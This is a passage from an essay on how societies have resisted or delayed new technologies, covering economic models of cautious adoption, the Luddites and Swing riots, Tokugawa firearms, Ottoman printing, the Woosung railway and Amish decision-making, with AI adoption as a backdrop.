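If the environment changes with probability u each generation, and each change makes a practice obsolete, the probability that the practice still fits after t generations is (1-u)^t. With u at 0.02, a practice has about an 82% chance of lasting ten generations. With u at 0.3, the chance is about 3%. Tradition is therefore least reliable when change is fastest, which may also be when people feel they need it most.

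The value of u varies between practices, even within the same society. The chemistry of cassava hasn't changed in a thousand years, so the old recipe still works, but a father's advice on choosing a trade may be out of date before his son finishes training.

Defenders of resistance can reply that people partly choose u. If people slow technological change, their inherited practices will suit their conditions for longer. The following table extends the example above to other rates of change.

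| Chance of change per generation (u) | Practice still fits after ten generations | Share of copiers in the end | Average payoff if people copy blindly | Average payoff if people copy, then check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 82% | 97% | 6 | 9.9 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 74% | 6 | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 36% | 6 | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | none | 6 | 8.0 |

Halving u, the chance that a practice stops working in a given generation, from 0.3 to 0.15 makes a practice about seven times as likely to last ten generations. But if people copy blindly, the average payoff is 6 at either rate of change. Copiers benefit at first from the slowdown, but this attracts more people to copying until the gain disappears. People who check what they copy keep a gain because they have to replace fewer practices. The gain is small with these numbers, and the model leaves out any benefits lost by slowing technology.

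A society may not control u anyway, because its environment also changes when neighbours use a machine it has banned and become richer or better armed.

### Waiting to learn about harm

Another argument for adopting technology slowly does not depend on inherited wisdom. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that could speed up growth but might prove disastrous. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have seriously harmful uses, which would come to light at an unpredictable time. If they do, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best approach is therefore to start with the sectors where the least could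 go wrong and add others as confidence grows.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which a new technology has a 20% initial probability of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to go back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

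If the damage from a disaster would exceed what a technology produces, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. The damage grows along with the technology's capability, and a sector that cannot switch back suffers it forever. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a total present value of about 71 times its first year's amount, while one that grows by 3.8% has a total of 500 times. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices little of their total value. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner.

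These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions, since an extra 1.2 percentage points of growth makes the permanent loss seven times as large. The model requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, because otherwise its total value would be infinite. It therefore cannot describe an intelligence explosion, in which growth would presumably be far higher than 4%. The model also assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it, so it supports slower deployment but does not address slower development.

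Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone is using the technology. They argue that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Each assumption holds for some harms. A few hospitals can discover that a diagnostic program misses tumours, but a small trial would not show how thirty years of relying on it affects doctors' own skills.

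Cultural resistance would only roughly match the caution that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. It may push in the right direction, because firms bear only part of the damage they cause and so tend to adopt new technology too fast. But the best policy delays a technology longest in the uses where it could do the most harm, and those are not necessarily the uses people object to most. A song composed by AI may offend more people than an AI system that helps run a power grid, although a grid failure would be much worse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, caution also declines as years pass safely, whereas a taboo may last long after the evidence has changed.

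### The reversal test

People may also defend a custom simply because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The survey offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with good service and 58% of those with poor service chose to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of either group wanted what the other group had. The power company is unlikely to have matched so many people with the service that suited them by chance.

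Bostrom and Ord call an irrational preference for how things are "status quo bias", and propose a test for it. When someone thinks raising some quantity would be bad, the test is whether they think lowering it would be bad too. If so, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence, which almost nobody wants to reduce, though many people oppose a safe method of increasing it.

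Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to answer the challenge. Evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The cost of changing may exceed the benefit, which may be why Americans still measure in miles. The change may be too risky. Or it may replace existing people with different ones, to whom nobody owed any benefit. They argue that none of these replies succeeds for intelligence. To address the cost of changing, they imagine a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain, and a gene therapy that exactly makes up for the loss. People would surely take the therapy. If the poison later cleared and they became cleverer than before, hardly anyone would want to put it back, even though they might once have rejected the same enhancement.

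The reversal test works best against people who want to keep things exactly as they are. Someone who wants technology to change more slowly passes it easily, because she already thinks that slowing down would be an improvement. The Fijian taboos could also pass, since generations of mothers have adjusted them to the same reef, much as evolution adapted the heart. Bostrom and Ord warn that this defence fails when the environment has changed. A taste for sugar helped people when calories were scarce, but now it makes them ill.

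Bostrom and Ord's treatment of risk is less convincing for technologies that people cannot withdraw. They argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to refuse a change, because the results may be better than expected as well as worse. But the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is indifferent to risk itself and still waits, because she will know more later and cannot undo a mistake. Bostrom and Ord add that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, which would include the arrival of superhuman AI.

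### Has modern culture lost its own tests?

The case for tradition so far assumes that something has tested it. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this is true of modern values. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection among them to keep up with changes in their environment and random changes in the cultures themselves. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that resisted change. War, famine and disease destroyed many of those that went wrong, and their neighbours took over the land. Today, according to Hanson, elites around the world share much the same culture, the economy doubles in less than twenty years, and whole cultures hardly ever die, so norms can drift uncorrected for generations. His main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which he expects to shrink the world's population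 and eventually halt innovation.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson compares the conservative instinct to error correction in a computer, because it makes people examine a change before they accept it. This argument supports only some resistance to new technology. If Hanson is right, values that have spread in the last century have never been through the selection that shaped older ones, so a person who objects to a technology on the basis of these newer values cannot claim the support of long experience. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he also writes that people have become less willing to follow rituals whose purpose they cannot see. That attitude could be dangerous in a village that depended on bitter cassava, although a chemist can now measure the cyanide and explain the extra steps needed to remove it.

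A reader of Hanson's later essay *AI is Acceleration* objected that he never makes clear what "adaptive" means. If it means lasting into the future, the reader argued, premodern cultures were not adaptive either, because modern culture displaced them. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need to have descendants. But a culture can spread because it is good at conquest or at keeping women at home, and neither makes life in it better. Falling birth rates may also partly reflect choices that people would defend, such as having fewer children and educating them for longer.

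Hanson worries about drift in the norms that people share and cannot easily change on their own. But he considers technology and business practice to be in good order, because firms still fail in large numbers and, he says, most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. On his account, people who resist new machines while their values change unexamined would be protecting the part of culture that selection still corrects.

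## What did workers who fought machines achieve?

For centuries before the factory, workers who objected to a machine could sometimes get the authorities to ban it. In 1552 the English Parliament banned the gig mill, a set of rollers covered in teasels that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Parliament said the mills spoiled good cloth, but the ban also protected the work of men who raised the nap by hand. Councils on the Continent were more open about protecting livelihoods. In 1412 Cologne's council refused a citizen permission to build a silk-twisting wheel because it would ruin people who lived by the craft. Leiden restricted the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, after its weavers rioted in the 1620s, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned the loom throughout his territories in 1685. A later emperor repeated the ban in 1719, which suggests that many people had ignored it. Merchants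 in Basel, beyond the emperor's reach, imported the looms and made their city a centre of the ribbon trade.

Guilds, the associations that controlled entry to a craft, were behind many such bans. Historians disagree about the guilds' overall effect. S. R. Epstein argued that they spread new techniques by training apprentices, while Sheilagh Ogilvie holds that they mostly protected their members' incomes.

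Two of the most repeated stories from this period are probably legends. In one, the council of Danzig had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly strangled or drowned. The story comes from an Italian book of 1636, which repeated what a traveller said he had seen and heard some fifty years earlier. In the other, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame, a knitting machine of 1589, because it would make her poor subjects beggars. Lee and his machine were real, but the speech usually attributed to her comes from a history of the trade published in 1831, and historians have found no record of it from her reign.

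English officials sometimes took the workers' side. According to Carl Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, government commissioners condemned the employers and supported the weavers in a West Country pay dispute in 1726 and 1727. By the end of the century, workers could no longer count on such help. A prosecution over a gig mill near Marlborough failed in 1795, and in 1809 Parliament repealed the old laws that regulated the woollen trade.

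### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The first Luddites were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire. They worked at home or in small workshops, making stockings on frames like Lee's, which they usually rented. They depended on these machines for their living but objected to how employers used them. They complained that hosiers had cut their rates, hired people who had served no apprenticeship and paid wages in goods. They also thought that "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide knitted cloth, were ruining the trade's reputation.

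In February 1811, knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed essential wires from knitting frames and left the wires in churches, to be returned when the frames' owners agreed to fair terms. Few owners agreed. On 11 March, magistrates dispersed a crowd of knitters in Nottingham, and that night some of the knitters destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. Two weeks later a public meeting resolved to restore the old rates, and by late April the attacks had stopped.

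The attacks resumed in the autumn as trade worsened. On 10 November, a crowd attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. Somebody inside shot one of the attackers dead, but the others broke in and destroyed the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone. Threatening letters now carried the name of Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who had smashed a frame in Leicester decades before. There is no good evidence that he existed. Jeff Horn estimates in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005) that the Midland Luddites made at least 100 attacks in this first wave and destroyed about 1,000 frames, or 4% of the 25,000 in the area.

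Parliament responded by making frame-breaking a capital crime. The law received royal assent on 20 March 1812; the date Horn gives, 14 February, is when the bill came before the Commons. The knitters also tried legal means. That summer their committee got a bill against some of the hosiers' practices through the Commons, but the Lords rejected it.

By then the movement had reached Yorkshire, where workers objected to the machines themselves. Gig mills and shearing frames could replace croppers, skilled men who raised the nap of woollen cloth and cut it level with heavy hand shears. From February 1812, croppers broke shearing frames around Huddersfield, and then armed groups attacked the larger mills. In April, William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fought off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Croppers later shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire,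 crowds attacked factories that used power looms, but they also rioted over food prices, and many of those involved were colliers or carters, whom the looms did not threaten.

The government sent 12,000 troops to the affected districts in 1812. Horn, like many historians, notes that Wellington began his campaign in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808 with fewer than 10,000. The comparison exaggerates a little, since another 5,000 men joined Wellington within days of his landing, but 12,000 was still an extraordinary number of troops to use against civilians. In January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York, three for murdering Horsfall and the rest for attacking Rawfolds or for robberies, many of them raids for arms. Horn says more than thirty Luddites were hanged in 1812 and 1813, but the usual counts for York, Lancaster and Chester total 27, and some of those people had taken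 part in food riots rather than machine-breaking.

Smaller outbreaks followed until early 1817. In June 1816, Luddites destroyed more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon, where it prospered.

### What the machine-breakers objected to

Eric Hobsbawm, in *The machine breakers* (1952), described much of the machine breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Workers who could not legally form a union could still threaten their employer's property. Striking miners near Newcastle smashed pumping engines in 1789, although the engines replaced nobody and the miners could not have worked deep seams without them. Historians now mostly reject the idea that these workers hated machines as such.

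The workers' choice of targets supports this view. In 1779, a crowd around Blackburn destroyed spinning jennies with more than 24 spindles, which suited factories, and left the smaller ones that families used at home. Yorkshire clothiers came to accept the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, because it fitted into their small workshops. Resistance lasted longer in the West Country, where the same machine replaced specialist workers.

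This explanation works less well for the croppers, who did want to keep certain machines out. But E. P. Thompson records in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that they had proposed introducing the machines gradually and finding other work for displaced men, or taxing machine-finished cloth to support the unemployed. They would have accepted compensation, so they were not defending their way of life unconditionally. They wanted time to adjust, which Polanyi thought the Crown had given English villagers during enclosure.

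Many people in the textile districts still shared a customary belief that masters owed workers a fair price and that trades should go to those who had served an apprenticeship. That belief helps explain why colliers joined attacks on looms, and why the authorities struggled to find informers in Nottinghamshire even after setting up a £2,000 reward fund.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

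Farm labourers fought a clearer battle against a machine in 1830. They had traditionally spent the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks with a flail, which could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. On 24 August, men destroyed one in the Elham Valley in Kent after warning local farmers to stop using them. Magistrates sentenced the first men they tried to only four days in gaol, and labourers elsewhere took this as approval. Over the next two years, more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties, often accompanied by letters signed "Swing".

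Bad harvests, low wages and news of revolution in France also contributed to the riots, so it was unclear how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth compared 9,674 parishes to find out in *Rage against the Machines* (2020). They located threshing machines by reading agricultural surveys and searching almost 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farm sales. At least one riot occurred in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

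That difference could be misleading. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or some other feature of a parish might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soil rather than heavy clay. Light soil made machines more likely, but it should not have caused riots in any other way. Parishes with lighter soil had more riots in 1830, and they had not had more unrest before. By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

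The larger figure should be treated with caution because most machines left no record. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the sources missed machines at the same rate everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. That is still more than twice the average for a parish. Wheat-growing parishes may also have had more riots because they laid off more men after the harvest, with or without machines, but the lack of earlier unrest makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

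Machines led to less unrest where labourers had other ways to support themselves. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers with little to live on besides wages. These comparisons do not use the soil method, so they are only suggestive, but they fit Polanyi's argument about enclosure.

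### How long the machines stayed away

Griffin and Horn give several cases in which machines stayed out of a district after workers had attacked them.

| Place | Machine | Attacks | When it came into wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somerset | Spinning jenny | 1776 and 1781 | Late 1780s |
| Leicester | Machines for spinning worsted | 1787 | About a generation later |
| Wiltshire and nearby | Gig mill | 1799 to 1802 | After 1815 |
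| Most of southern England | Threshing machine | 1830 to 1832 | At least a generation later |

The threshing machine is the most impressive case. *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), an early version of the Swing study, found that farmers in the affected areas adopted labour-saving machinery more slowly for decades. It estimates that between 1832 and 1853, a parish at an average distance from the attacks adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where attacks had happened. The main text of the 2020 article omits this result. Farmers may also have had reasons other than fear to delay. Labour was cheap in the southern counties, and a farmer who dismissed his threshers might have to help support them through local taxes. The radical journalist William Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that threshing machines were not profitable.

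Some of the other delays did the workers little lasting good. Horn considers the West Country woollen workers the most successful of England's industrial machine-breakers, but their region was already losing trade to Yorkshire. The croppers in Yorkshire failed within a few years. According to figures Thompson quotes, the number of gig mills there rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of machine-driven shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 shearmen, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work.

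### Why the British state changed sides

In *The Technology Trap*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2019) argues that for most of history, rulers had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and much to fear from the unrest they might cause. Rulers therefore often blocked such machines, which kept their economies poor. Britain escaped this trap because merchants and manufacturers gained influence in Parliament, while workers had no vote. Rivalry between states also made falling behind more dangerous. Lancashire magistrates argued as early as 1779 that destroying cotton machines would only drive them abroad and harm British trade.

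Frey does not think the workers were foolish to resist. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's estimate that output per worker in Britain grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. Most workers who lost their trades did not live to share in the later gains.

Local officials were slower than ministers to turn against the workers. During the Swing riots, some magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, and the Home Secretary reprimanded them. Courts sentenced 252 people to death after the riots, but the authorities executed only nineteen.

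France is a useful test of Frey's account because it faced the same foreign competition. In the 1780s its government was also promoting English-style machines, and mechanisation was speeding up. But in the summer of 1789, attacks on machines became part of a revolution. Crowds around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies between July and October. In Saint-Étienne, metalworkers wrecked the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had spent six years developing machines to make forks and other metal goods. He later moved his fork-making to the Vosges, where it flourished while the trade died out in Saint-Étienne. In Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor on 9 September, partly because he had favoured machines. The next day the city's leaders banned mechanised spinning, even though this put at least 800 people out of work, and local firms quietly dropped their plans to buy more machines. Substantial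 investment in machines did not resume in Troyes until about 1800.

Horn concludes that British manufacturers could rely on the state to defeat machine-breakers, while their French counterparts feared what a crowd might do next. Both governments wanted machines because of their rivalry, but they also had to be able to overcome opposition to them. For about ten years, French officials could not do so safely.

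Horn's explanation has critics. Charles Ballot, a historian of French industry, did not think that workers' hostility was a serious obstacle to machines. Horn himself lists war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials among the reasons French industry fell a generation behind. *The Path Not Taken* (2012), a review of his later book, says he argues that state intervention in response to machine-breaking set France on a different route to industrialisation, one that historians have underrated. On that reading, French workers delayed industrialisation and changed its form.

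### The dockworkers' contract of 2025

Unions have since given workers a safer way to bargain over machines. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. During the strike, its president, Harold Daggett, demanded a ban on both semi-automated and fully automated equipment. The strike ended once the two sides agreed on pay. They did not settle the automation dispute until January 2025, as Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* reports.

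Nearly 99% of the ILA members who voted approved the deal on 25 February 2025, and the two sides signed it on 11 March. It runs from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2030. The *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' alliance, raises top basic pay by 62%, from $39 to $63 an hour. Its article on new technology sets up a committee, audits and guidelines for protecting the workforce. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that employers may introduce limited automation in container handling if they guarantee union jobs. According to Supply Chain Dive, the union says employers must also consult it much earlier, before they buy software or equipment.

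The dockworkers did not get the ban Daggett had asked for. According to *Strike Averted*, a summary of the tentative agreement by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the deal protects current jobs and provides a framework for introducing semi-automated cranes. But the union won higher pay and a formal role in decisions about technology, which the framework knitters had sought without lasting success. Its power came from controlling a bottleneck, since a three-day strike was enough to raise shipping prices and leave cargo waiting at about three dozen ports. The protection covers only those ports and expires in 2030. Terminals in Rotterdam and Los Angeles already use automated equipment, so manufacturers can keep improving it despite the contract.

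English machine-breakers faced the same limit. They won local delays and sometimes better pay, but they could not keep a useful machine out of the country for long. In April 1826, Lancashire handloom weavers smashed about 1,000 power looms in one of the largest attacks of the period. The number of power looms in Britain still rose from 14,150 in 1820 to 55,500 in 1829, according to estimates by the journalist Edward Baines (1835).

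## How did rulers and religious communities keep technologies out?

Rulers had better ways to keep a technology out than machine-breakers did. They could license its makers, search travellers for it and punish anyone who used it without permission. Some religious communities have refused technologies for generations with no sanction stronger than excluding a member. Writers most often cite Japan's abandonment of the gun and the Ottoman ban on printing, but historians now doubt both accounts.

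### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

According to tradition, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were copying them within two years, and by the 1590s about 30% of the soldiers who invaded Korea were gunners. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars and from 1603 ruled as shoguns, military rulers over about 250 lords who had their own armies.

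In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword. Kirkus Reviews (1979) dates this period from 1637 to the arrival of American warships in 1853, and calls it history's one success in turning back the clock. Perrin thought that the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman from a distance. Japan could indulge them because its islands were hard to invade. He also took the episode as proof that a society without economic growth could be prosperous and civilised. In *a giant step back*, Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

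The shoguns did restrict guns, mainly to prevent other lords from rearming and to keep weapons from bandits. From 1607 they required the gunsmiths of Nagahama, a major centre of the trade, to report sales in advance. Later they paid these smiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not need to sell in secret. Guards on the roads to Edo, now Tokyo, searched for guns entering the city. Officials near Edo began licensing hunters' guns in the 1660s, and in the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended controls to the rest of the country. Gunsmiths in Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, but at most 500 a year by about 1700.

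Japanese historians nevertheless reject Perrin's thesis. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their evidence, much of it from lords' surveys of their own domains. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the samurai only 200. Such surveys missed any hidden guns, so the true numbers were probably higher.

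Villagers used these guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from crops, and *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) treats them mainly as farm tools. On paper, the lord usually owned the guns, but the village decided who could use them. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village considered him selfish and gave it to a more trustworthy neighbour. When villagers stopped using a gun, they might seal it so that nobody could fire it. Peasants sometimes took guns to protests, but they fired them as signals, and the lords generally did not shoot at the peasants either. Both sides shot to kill in the Shimabara-Amakusa uprising of 1637 and 1638. Afterward, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

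Perrin was right that military technology stood still. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but their armies kept the older matchlock. Samurai turned marksmanship into a martial art, with its own schools and more than 200 instructional scrolls. Japan fought no major war, at home or abroad, for two centuries after the uprising, and this peace explains the lack of change at least as well as any dislike of guns. Technological restraint means giving up something one has reason to want, and the shoguns had little reason to want better guns while they had no enemy to fight.

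That changed after 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron and demanded that Japan open its ports. In 1865 the Chōshū domain, which opposed the shogun, bought about 7,300 foreign rifles through a British merchant. It defeated the shogun's army the following year, and the shogunate fell in 1868. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on whether societies could hold back AI, still lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms among the precedents, although the evidence doesn't support it.

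### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened another in the 1560s. But the first officially approved press for Turkish books, which were printed in Arabic script, published nothing until 1729, almost three centuries after printing began in Europe. The usual explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned such printing in the 1480s, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

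Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, concluded that the ban was a rumour that started in Europe. According to Blair (2023), who taught her, Schwartz traced it to a single passage in a 1584 French book by André Thevet, a traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Nobody has found the decree for either of the alleged bans. Schwartz found only two decrees about printing by sultans, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to open the press that published the book of 1729.

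The missing decrees prove little by themselves, because the Ottoman archives contain no edicts from before 1553. Other travellers also disagreed about whether there was a ban. Nicolas de Nicolay, who visited in the sixteenth century, wrote that Jewish printers were not permitted to print in Turkish or Arabic. Luigi Marsigli, who spoke Turkish and lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner in the 1680s, denied that there was a ban. He said the Turks did not print because they wanted to protect the livelihoods of copyists. He claimed there were 90,000 copyists in Istanbul, which is surely an exaggeration. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, accepts most of Schwartz's findings but argues that there was still a ban "in practical effect", since Muslims did not print for more than two centuries despite offers from foreigners.

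The evidence does not establish that a ban kept presses out of the Ottoman Empire, because low demand or pressure from copyists could also have done so. If a ban had been holding back eager readers and printers, its removal in 1727 should have brought a rush of new presses. But few people followed Müteferrika's example, and work at his press stopped for long periods after he died in 1747, which suggests that demand was low. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of Ottoman printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century.

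Others had printed Arabic script in the empire before Müteferrika. A Christian press in Aleppo published religious books in Arabic from 1706 to 1711. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the long delay to the sultan's need for religious support. The ulema, the empire's religious scholars, taught Muslims that the sultan had a right to rule, which made people more willing to pay taxes. Much of the ulema's authority came from their control of teaching, in which a student learned a text by reading it aloud to a master. Printed books would have allowed people to learn without the ulema. A sultan therefore had to weigh the wealth that printing would bring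 his subjects against the risk that they would become less willing to pay him taxes.

In the model, θ measures how productively people may use the technology, with θ = 1 meaning no use. The ruler's revenue is proportional to θe^(γθ), where γ measures the technology's effect on his legitimacy and is negative if the technology undermines it. The table applies this formula to an invented example in which limited printing would raise the taxable surplus by 25% and free printing would double it. Revenue without printing is 100.

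| Effect on legitimacy | Revenue with limited printing | Revenue with free printing | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight damage (γ = -0.2) | 119 | 164 | Allow it freely |
| Serious damage (γ = -0.8) | 102 | 90 | Allow some uses |
| Severe damage (γ = -1.5) | 86 | 45 | Suppress it |

The model can explain why the sultans quickly adopted firearms, which strengthened the army that kept them in power, but banned printing in Arabic script. Jewish and Armenian books did not threaten the ulema, and inspectors could easily enforce a ban on one script without reading every title. According to Coşgel and colleagues, European rulers had come to depend less on the Church before printing arrived. They think the sultans relaxed their restrictions in the eighteenth century because local notables had become an alternative source of support.

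The permission of 1727 fits this account fairly well, because it excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and interpretation of the Koran, the subjects on which the ulema's authority rested. But Coşgel and colleagues assume that the sultans restricted printing, which historians dispute for the period before 1727. They also have no way to measure how much printing would have damaged a sultan's legitimacy, so their model shows that a ban could have been rational, but not that there was one.

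Once printing had begun, the ulema did not act like a group determined to keep it out. Başaran (2023) shows in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* that the empire's chief religious official approved Müteferrika's press on condition that scholars checked its books. Senior ulema were also prominent among those who revived the press later in the century. Coşgel and colleagues could reply that the ulema had already lost much of their power by then. But Sabev (2019) points out that Müteferrika himself initiated the press, with support from the authorities, so earlier sultans may never have received a proposal they thought worth supporting.

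### The Woosung railway

The destruction of China's first working commercial railway is much better documented. In the 1870s a company led by the British trading firm Jardine Matheson bought land between Shanghai and Woosung, a port about 14 kilometres away. It told Chinese officials that it was building a road, then laid narrow-gauge track and brought in locomotives. The first section opened in the summer of 1876. In August a train killed a man on the line, and protests and diplomatic complaints followed.

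That October the two sides agreed that the Chinese authorities would buy the railway for 285,000 taels of silver, in instalments over a year, while the company kept running trains. Passengers used it heavily. After the last payment in October 1877, Shen Baozhen, the region's governor-general, had the track torn up. His government sent the equipment to Taiwan, where officials hoped to build another line but could not find the money.

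*Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway* (1973), by the historian David Pong, argues that Shen mainly objected to foreigners building on Chinese soil without permission. Shen had previously run the Fuzhou Navy Yard, where French engineers helped the Chinese build steamships, so he did not oppose machinery in general. Foreigners at the time blamed superstition, and villagers did worry about graves, drainage and feng shui, the belief that the arrangement of a landscape affects people's fortunes. Many officials also feared that railways would put boatmen and carters out of work and help foreign armies invade.

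Pong's explanation accounts for the purchase better than for the demolition. Once the line was Chinese property, the authorities could have kept it, and Li Hongzhang, the most powerful of the reforming officials, thought they should. Shen may have feared that a working railway would encourage foreigners to demand more railways. The surviving contracts, letters and newspapers establish what happened but contain less evidence about his motives. They include little about villagers' views except through officials and foreign reporters.

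Shanghai did not have a railway to Woosung again until 1898. Elsewhere the delay was shorter. A Chinese mining company opened a coal railway near Tangshan in 1881, at first using mules to pull the wagons. But China still had only about 400 kilometres of track in 1895, while Japan, which had opened its first railway in 1872, had more than 3,000. Opposition to railways caused only part of this delay, because the government was also short of money and reluctant to borrow abroad. Defeat by Japan in the war of 1894 and 1895 discredited most of the remaining opposition.

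### How the Amish decide

The Amish are a Christian group descended from Swiss and south German Anabaptists, many of whom moved to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. Old Order Amish families do not own cars, connect their homes to the electricity grid or watch television. Most of them use some modern equipment and do not think machines are evil, but they object to uses that they believe would weaken families, encourage pride or make neighbours less dependent on one another.

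Each Amish church district sets its own rules, and no central authority decides for all of them. A district is usually 25 to 40 households that worship in one another's homes. Its leaders are a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all unpaid men whom the members nominate and then select by lot. Each district has an Ordnung, a largely unwritten code that covers technology and matters such as dress. Twice a year, before communion, the leaders review the Ordnung with the baptised members, men and women, who each say whether they accept it. A serious disagreement can postpone communion, so leaders have a strong reason to avoid rules that many members would resist.

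A new device often enters a district when somebody starts using it. If neighbours complain, the leaders may ask the owner to get rid of it or wait to see what effect it has. They can then allow it, forbid it or permit it only for some purposes. A member who persistently breaks the rules may face excommunication and shunning, which limits ordinary dealings with other members. People who grow up in the community but never join have broken no vow, so they usually avoid this penalty.

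These decisions can be very specific, as they were with the telephone. Diane Zimmerman Umble explains in *Holding the Line* (1996) that some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early 1900s, but their churches decided against them around 1910. A telephone in the kitchen could interrupt a meal, spread gossip and replace visits, and it connected the household to the outside world at all hours. But families also needed to call doctors and vets, and from the 1930s the churches began to tolerate telephones shared by several households, often in a small shed at the end of a lane. People had to walk to use them, and incoming calls didn't interrupt meals.

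Here the Amish combined refusal with redirection by changing how the device fitted into daily life. The compromise works best for a large object that stays where neighbours can see it. Districts find mobile phones harder to control, since a member can carry one in a pocket and many Amish builders and shopkeepers want one for work.

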